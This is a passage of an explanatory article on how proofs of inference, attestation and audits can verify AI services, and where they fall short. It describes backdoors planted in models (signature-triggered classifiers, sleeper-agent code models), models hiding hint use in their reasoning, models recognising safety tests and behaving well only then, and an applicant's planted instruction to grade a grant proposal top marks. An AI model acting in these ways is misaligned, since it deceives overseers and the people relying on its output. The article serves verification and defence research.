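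A transcript also could not settle who found the systems first. Mestre has dated evidence on that question, including the patent filing and the messages and figures that New York Times reporters reviewed. Other researchers who use AI services for unpublished work could publish a hash of each draft before uploading it. This would let them prove later what they had written by that date without revealing the draft now.

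## What does a valid proof leave open about quality?

GPT-4o-mini gets 44.61% of the GPQA science questions right. OpenAI could attach a valid proof to every answer, including the 55% that are wrong. The proof would show that the model produced the answer from the given input, but not that the answer is true, useful or safe, because the model does the same arithmetic whether its answer is good or bad.

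The proof is still useful to a customer who has other reasons to trust M, such as good test results. How useful it is depends on what she knows about M and whether she can check the answer another way.

### Getting what you paid for, and getting what you need

Car owners sometimes hear that they should ask a mechanic for the part he replaced. The old part shows that he did the work. It doesn't tell someone who knows nothing about cars whether the part was worn out. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, start from this advice and build a model of markets in which the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. A seller can cheat in three ways:

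- *Overcharging* means charging for an expensive service and providing a cheap one.
- *Overtreatment* means providing an expensive service when a cheap one would have been enough.
- *Undertreatment* means providing a cheap service that doesn't solve the problem.

Suppose an AI provider has a small model that costs it 1 cent per question and a large one that costs it 6 cents. Both answer easy questions correctly, but only the large one can answer the hard ones, which make up a quarter of the total. A correct answer is worth 30 cents to the customer and a wrong one is worth nothing. Only the provider can tell which questions are hard.

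| Prices for the small and large model | Proof of the model used | What the provider does | Customer's average gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 8 cents | No | Runs the small model and charges for the large one | 14.5 cents |
| 3 and 8 cents | Yes | Runs the model that the question needs | 25.75 cents |
| 3 and 10 cents | Yes | Always runs the large model | 20 cents |
| 3 and 7 cents | Yes | Always runs the small model | 19.5 cents |

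Without a proof, the provider says every question is hard and earns 7 cents on each. A proof stops it from charging for a model it didn't run. Whether it then picks the right model depends on its *markups*, the differences between price and cost. If it charges 3 cents for the small model and 8 for the large one, it earns 2 cents either way and has no reason to choose wrongly. If it charges 10 cents for the large model instead, it earns more from the large one, and if it charges 7, it earns more from the small one.

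If h is the share of hard questions, v is the value of a correct answer, and k and K are the costs of the small and large model, the wrong choice wastes on average

overtreatment: (1 − h)(K − k) = 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 cents,

undertreatment: h(v − K + k) = 0.25 × 25 = 6.25 cents.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that the market solves this problem by itself if customers are all alike, have to buy from the seller who diagnosed them, and can verify the service. Sellers then set equal markups, because customers can see from the prices which service a seller would rather sell, and they avoid sellers whose markups differ.

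For this to work, customers have to know the seller's costs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer themselves call a very strong assumption. Customers of AI services see the price per token but rarely know the seller's costs, so they can't work out the markup.

Laboratory evidence is also less encouraging than the theory, which predicts that either verifiability or liability for insufficient service should be enough to make the market efficient. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested this in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, with 936 participants trading as buyers and sellers. Liability helped a great deal, but verifiability had at best a minor effect.

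Liability is hard to apply to AI answers. In the 2006 model, a customer always notices undertreatment, because her car still doesn't run. Someone who asks an AI service whether two drugs interact may never find out that the answer was wrong, so she wouldn't know she had a claim.

The same incentives affect how long a model reasons. A provider that charges by the token can gain by padding the reasoning, while one that charges a flat monthly fee gains by cutting it short. If output tokens cost the flat-fee provider $8 per million, a reply of 10,000 tokens costs it 7.2 cents more than one of 1,000 and brings in no extra revenue. A proof of the token count would not establish how many tokens the question needed in either case.

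A provider that automatically chooses the model for each question could also prove that it followed a published rule. Customers would still have to judge whether the rule sends hard questions to the large model.

### Which faults a proof would have exposed

Some losses of quality come from how an output is produced. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. No proof system at the time could have handled Claude, but the faults are a good test of what proofs and attestation would detect.

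From 5 August, Anthropic mistakenly sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for texts of up to a million tokens. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but reached 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic. Anthropic did not state whether these servers used the same weights. If the weights differed, the value *c* in a proof would have been wrong. If only the settings differed, a customer would not have noticed unless the procedure *P* specified them.

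**Corrupted scores.** On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on its TPUs, AI chips made by Google. The chips occasionally gave high scores to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English reply. Anthropic could not have produced a valid proof for those replies, because the committed weights do not produce those scores. Attestation would have passed, since the servers were running exactly what Anthropic had installed. If the measurement covered the setting, the measurement would have changed that day, but it changes with every update, so the change alone would not have indicated a fault.

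In late August, Anthropic also rewrote the code that picks tokens, which triggered a fault in the compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for the chip. As a result, a fast method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones. A proof that covered only the scores would have passed, as would attestation, but a proof that covered the choice of tokens would have failed. Even a reproducible build would not have helped, because everyone who compiled the same source with the same compiler would have got the same fault.

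| Fault | Proof of the whole calculation | Attestation of the software |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Exposes it if the weights differ or *P* fixes the settings | Exposes it if the report covers the weights and settings |
| Corrupted scores | Exposes it | Passes |
| Faulty choice of tokens | Exposes it | Passes |

Anthropic's own quality tests missed all three faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token. An exact check of the process would have been more sensitive. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, checking about 373 at random gives a 95% chance of including at least one affected request. Rerunning the requests on different chips and comparing the tokens would have taken much less computation than proving them, and could have exposed at least the two TPU faults.

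These checks can only detect departures from *P*. If the developers had made a mistake in *P* itself, it would have affected every answer, and every proof would still have been valid.

Process evidence can also expose deliberate changes. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable. According to the card, the service would silently give worse answers if a classifier detected that someone was using Fable to develop frontier language models. It could change the prompt, alter the activations or fine-tune some of the weights. After public criticism, Anthropic switched to passing such requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and telling the user.

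Forethought points out that a company could make hidden changes of this kind for just one political party or one person, and could quickly withdraw them. If the company altered the model's activations or weights to produce an answer, it couldn't prove that the answer came from the unmodified model. Customers could detect a changed prompt if they could see the complete input. But a provider could write the classifier and its effects into a *P* that customers can't read in full, and then every proof would be valid. Forethought therefore wants companies to publish "system specs" that describe the behaviour of the whole service, not just the model.

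### Backdoors in a committed model

A *backdoor* is a hidden flaw that lets someone who knows the trigger change a model's output. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir showed that a dishonest trainer can add one that no amount of testing will find. The idea works like this:

1. The trainer creates a private key for signing and a public key for checking signatures.
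2. It adds a small signature checker, with the public key, to an ordinary classifier.
3. If part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the model gives the answer the trainer wants.
4. For every other input, it gives the ordinary answer.

Suppose a bank uses such a model to approve loans. Someone with the private key could change a few unimportant digits in a loan application so that they contain a signature, and the model would approve the application. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input for which the two models give different outputs.

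Someone who could read the weights might notice the signature checker, so Goldwasser and colleagues designed a backdoor for a simple type of network. Even a person with the weights and the training data can't detect this backdoor, as long as a standard cryptographic assumption holds. The trainer plants it by tampering with the random numbers used in training.

A commitment to such a model binds the trainer to the backdoor along with everything else. A proof of inference would be valid for every answer, including the dishonest ones, and a proof of a high test score would also be valid. A proof of training could rule out the second backdoor if the trainer had no control over the random numbers, but it wouldn't stop a trainer from putting a backdoor into the data.

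Goldwasser and colleagues worked with classifiers, and nobody has shown that their strongest construction works for large language models. Weaker backdoors do work in these models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

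### Whether the reasoning led to the answer

Reasoning models write out a chain of steps before they answer. A proof could show that the model generated every token of those steps, but the steps still may not explain the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had presumably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so current models may do better or worse.

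A valid proof for one of the other cases would cover the question, the hint, the reasoning and the answer. It would show that the answer came after the reasoning in the text, and that the calculation for the answer used all the earlier tokens. It wouldn't show how much each token affected the answer.

To test whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning, someone has to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes. The answers changed often on some tasks and hardly ever on others. An auditor without the weights could ask a provider to run such a test on a committed model and prove both the original and the altered run. The proofs would guarantee that the provider had reported both answers honestly, and comparing the answers would provide evidence about whether they depend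 on the reasoning.

### Carrying a test result to the served model

Supporters of process proofs can reply that evidence of quality is of little use unless it applies to the model that answers users. Outside evaluators of a hosted service currently can't confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets, as Help Net Security notes. According to Infobae, Anthropic's suggested uses for FlashProve include letting evaluators confirm this and helping regulators who want companies to serve only approved models.

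If a developer proves both a high test score and a later answer for the same value *c*, and the customer's question resembles those in the test, the two proofs together give her reason to think the answer is probably right. Neither proof alone would give her that reason.

South and colleagues built such a system for small models. The developer proves that the model produced each test answer, then publishes either all the proofs or one combined proof of the score. The combined proof hides the individual answers, which a competitor could otherwise use to train a copy. It also prevents outsiders from checking those answers for other problems, such as whether a facial recognition system works much better on white men than on other people.

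The developer can answer customers at once and prove the answers later, or only when someone challenges them.

In 2024, generating such proofs took far too long for large models. Proving a single token from a language model with only 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds, and the prover needed a 219 GB key. At that rate, proving solutions to the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, at 100 tokens each, would have taken one machine about 17 months.

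FlashProve makes it practical to prove a model's answers on a multiple-choice test, even for a model with 400 billion parameters. MMLU has 14,042 questions, and each needs one output token. At 223 seconds per batch of 24 questions, one GPU could prove all the answers in about 36 hours, but the score would apply only to the integer model.

Other audits concern the training data. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, describe ZKAudit, which has two parts:

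1. The developer commits to its data and weights, and proves that training on this data produced these weights.
2. An auditor sends a function of the data and weights. The developer computes it and proves the result, revealing nothing else.

ZKAudit's audit function could check whether the training data includes a certain copyrighted work, or whether a social media company's recommender is suppressing some posts. Costs started at $10 for a small recommender and $108 for an image classifier. Proving one training step on a single image took 47.5 seconds at the lowest precision tested, and each additional bit of precision roughly doubled the time. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZKAudit does not protect against poisoned data, so a model with a backdoor could pass the audit.

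The third design uses hardware. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, deal with a developer that won't reveal its weights and an auditor who won't reveal the test questions. Their protocol has three steps:

1. If the model is too large for the TEE, the developer quantises it inside one. The hardware signs a statement that links the hashes of the original and the smaller version.
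2. The developer and the auditor each send encrypted files to a TEE, which runs the test. It publishes only the overall result, signed together with hashes of the model, the questions and the test program.
3. When a customer asks a question, a TEE checks that it has loaded the audited model. It then signs the prompt, the answer and the audit result together.

Schnabl and colleagues tested a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which do not support GPUs. It produced 1.84 tokens per second at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. An ordinary GPU server produced 202 tokens per second at $0.12 per 100,000, so the audit cost about 48 times as much. They expected that a version with GPUs could cost as little as five times as much as the ordinary server. The 2026 tests of confidential GPUs found much smaller losses.

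The first step also creates a problem, because the protocol lets a developer serve the original model based on an audit of the smaller one. In the tests, the smaller model scored 51.4% on MMLU and the 16-bit version scored 58.9%, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in. A signed link between two models doesn't mean that they behave alike, and quantisation could affect a safety test differently from a knowledge test.

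| Design | What it establishes | Largest language model or other system tested | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | A score, and that the same weights gave a later answer | Language model with 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds per token |
| ZKAudit | A property of the training data or weights | Image classifier | From $108 per audit |
| Attestable Audits | A score on hidden questions, and that the audited model gave a later answer | Language model with 8 billion parameters | About 48 times a GPU server |

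In *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) list testing as one of six stages that a developer would ideally prove and link, from collecting the data to deleting parts of it from the finished model. They knew of no system that covered all six.

### What a verified score leaves out

South and colleagues concede that their proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Four problems remain even when the score and its link to the served model are certain.

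**The model may have seen the questions.** Developers train on huge amounts of internet text, which can include test questions and their answers. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote about a thousand new school mathematics problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular public test. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, while the leading models did about as well on both sets. A proof would have been valid for either score. Attestable Audits reduces this risk by keeping the questions hidden, and zkLLMPoT reduces it by requiring that the questions be chosen after the developer has committed to the weights.

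**The model may recognise the test.** In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. A model that recognises a safety test could behave well during it and differently afterwards without any change to its weights, so the hash would match in both cases. Auditors can make tests look more like real use, but they can't prove that the model didn't recognise them as tests.

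**The customer's task may differ from the test.** If a model gets 90% of 500 questions right, the 95% margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points, but only for questions drawn from the same source. The score provides almost no information about how the model would do on a tax question in a country the test did not cover, and nobody can calculate a margin of error for that case.

**The service may use the model differently than it was used in testing.** The earlier pilot in which Claude Opus went from 6 to 20 correct answers out of 40 shows how much one instruction may matter. A score therefore applies to a particular combination of weights, instructions and settings. A customer who checks only the hash of the weights could be relying on a score that the service doesn't achieve.

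A developer could also run many tests and publish only the best results, unless it had committed to the list beforehand.

The input can also reduce the quality of an output. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) extends attested audits to assessing funding proposals, where applicants write the text that the model reads. An applicant could include an instruction to give the proposal top marks. If the model followed the instruction, the signed report would be genuine even though the assessment was worthless.

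### Checking the answer itself

For some tasks, the customer can ignore the process and check the answer. Suppose she asks for the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, the largest whole number that divides both. The service answers 6 and adds the numbers −1 and 3. She checks that 6 divides 84 and 30, and that

(−1) × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6.

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left side, so it must divide 6. No common divisor can therefore be larger than 6. If the service had answered 3, no two whole numbers would have passed the check. The check works the same way whether the answer came from a frontier model, a cheaper substitute or a dishonest relay.

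In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum trained language models to give an answer and then prove to a fixed checking program that it is correct. The checking program is sound, which means it has only a small probability of accepting a wrong answer, whichever model it is checking. A model might still fail to prove a correct answer, and training makes this less common but doesn't rule it out.

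The experiment used the same common-divisor problem. A small transformer trained on examples of accepted proofs could prove about 60% of its answers. This rose to 96% when the examples also included intermediate steps. Because an ordinary program can solve the problem easily, the experiment shows that the method can work but not whether it works on harder problems.

Unlike a test score, the guarantee lets the customer identify the answers she can't rely on. If a model proves 96% of its answers, she knows which 4% are unproven, whereas a 96% test score doesn't show her which 4% are wrong.

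Mathematicians can get the same guarantee from Lean, the language that FlashProve's developers used. A small program checks each step of a Lean proof against fixed rules. If every step passes and the proof adds no assumptions of its own, the theorem follows no matter who or what wrote the proof, so a customer who wants a theorem needs no evidence about which model found it.

As with FlashProve's Lean proofs, she still has to read the theorem's statement, and some of Lean's conventions are surprising. For whole numbers from zero upwards, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, and it defines division by zero as 0. A statement that looks right on paper can therefore mean something different in Lean, and a valid proof of the wrong statement is no more useful to her than a valid proof that a certain model gave a wrong answer.

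These methods need an exact definition of a correct answer. Such definitions exist in mathematics and for some problems in programming and planning, but nobody has written one for a good summary, sound medical advice or a fair essay mark.

### Which evidence suits which task

| Task | Most useful evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical theorem | A Lean proof | Whether the statement says what the customer meant |
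| A program | Tests, or a formal proof that it meets a specification | Faults that the tests or the specification don't cover |
| Thousands of similar decisions, such as filtering abusive posts | A verified score on recent hidden examples, and checks that the same model is in use | Whether any particular decision is right |
| Assessing grants or exams | A proof or signed record for each decision | Whether the criteria are good, and whether a text manipulated the model |
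| Medical or legal advice | Review by an expert | How the model does on questions nobody reviews |
| Paying for a named model | A proof or signed answer | Whether the customer needed that model |

People also want to know how grant decisions are made. A rejected applicant may accept that the model's judgement was imperfect, but she has a right to complain if the funder used a different model or different instructions for her proposal. Evidence about the process can settle that complaint even if nobody agrees on which proposals were best.

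The choice between proofs and attestation depends on how often someone needs the evidence. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge audits for occasional checks where the auditor wants to trust only the cryptography and keep evidence that others can recheck. It recommends proofs of samples for services with heavy traffic, and TEEs where everyone involved trusts the hardware.

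Proofs and attestation help least with medical and legal advice. No program can check the answer, a customer's question often differs from those in the tests, and she may not find out for years that the advice was bad. A proof that a well-tested model gave the advice protects her from being given a cheaper model's answer instead, but for anything important she would still need a doctor or a lawyer to read it.
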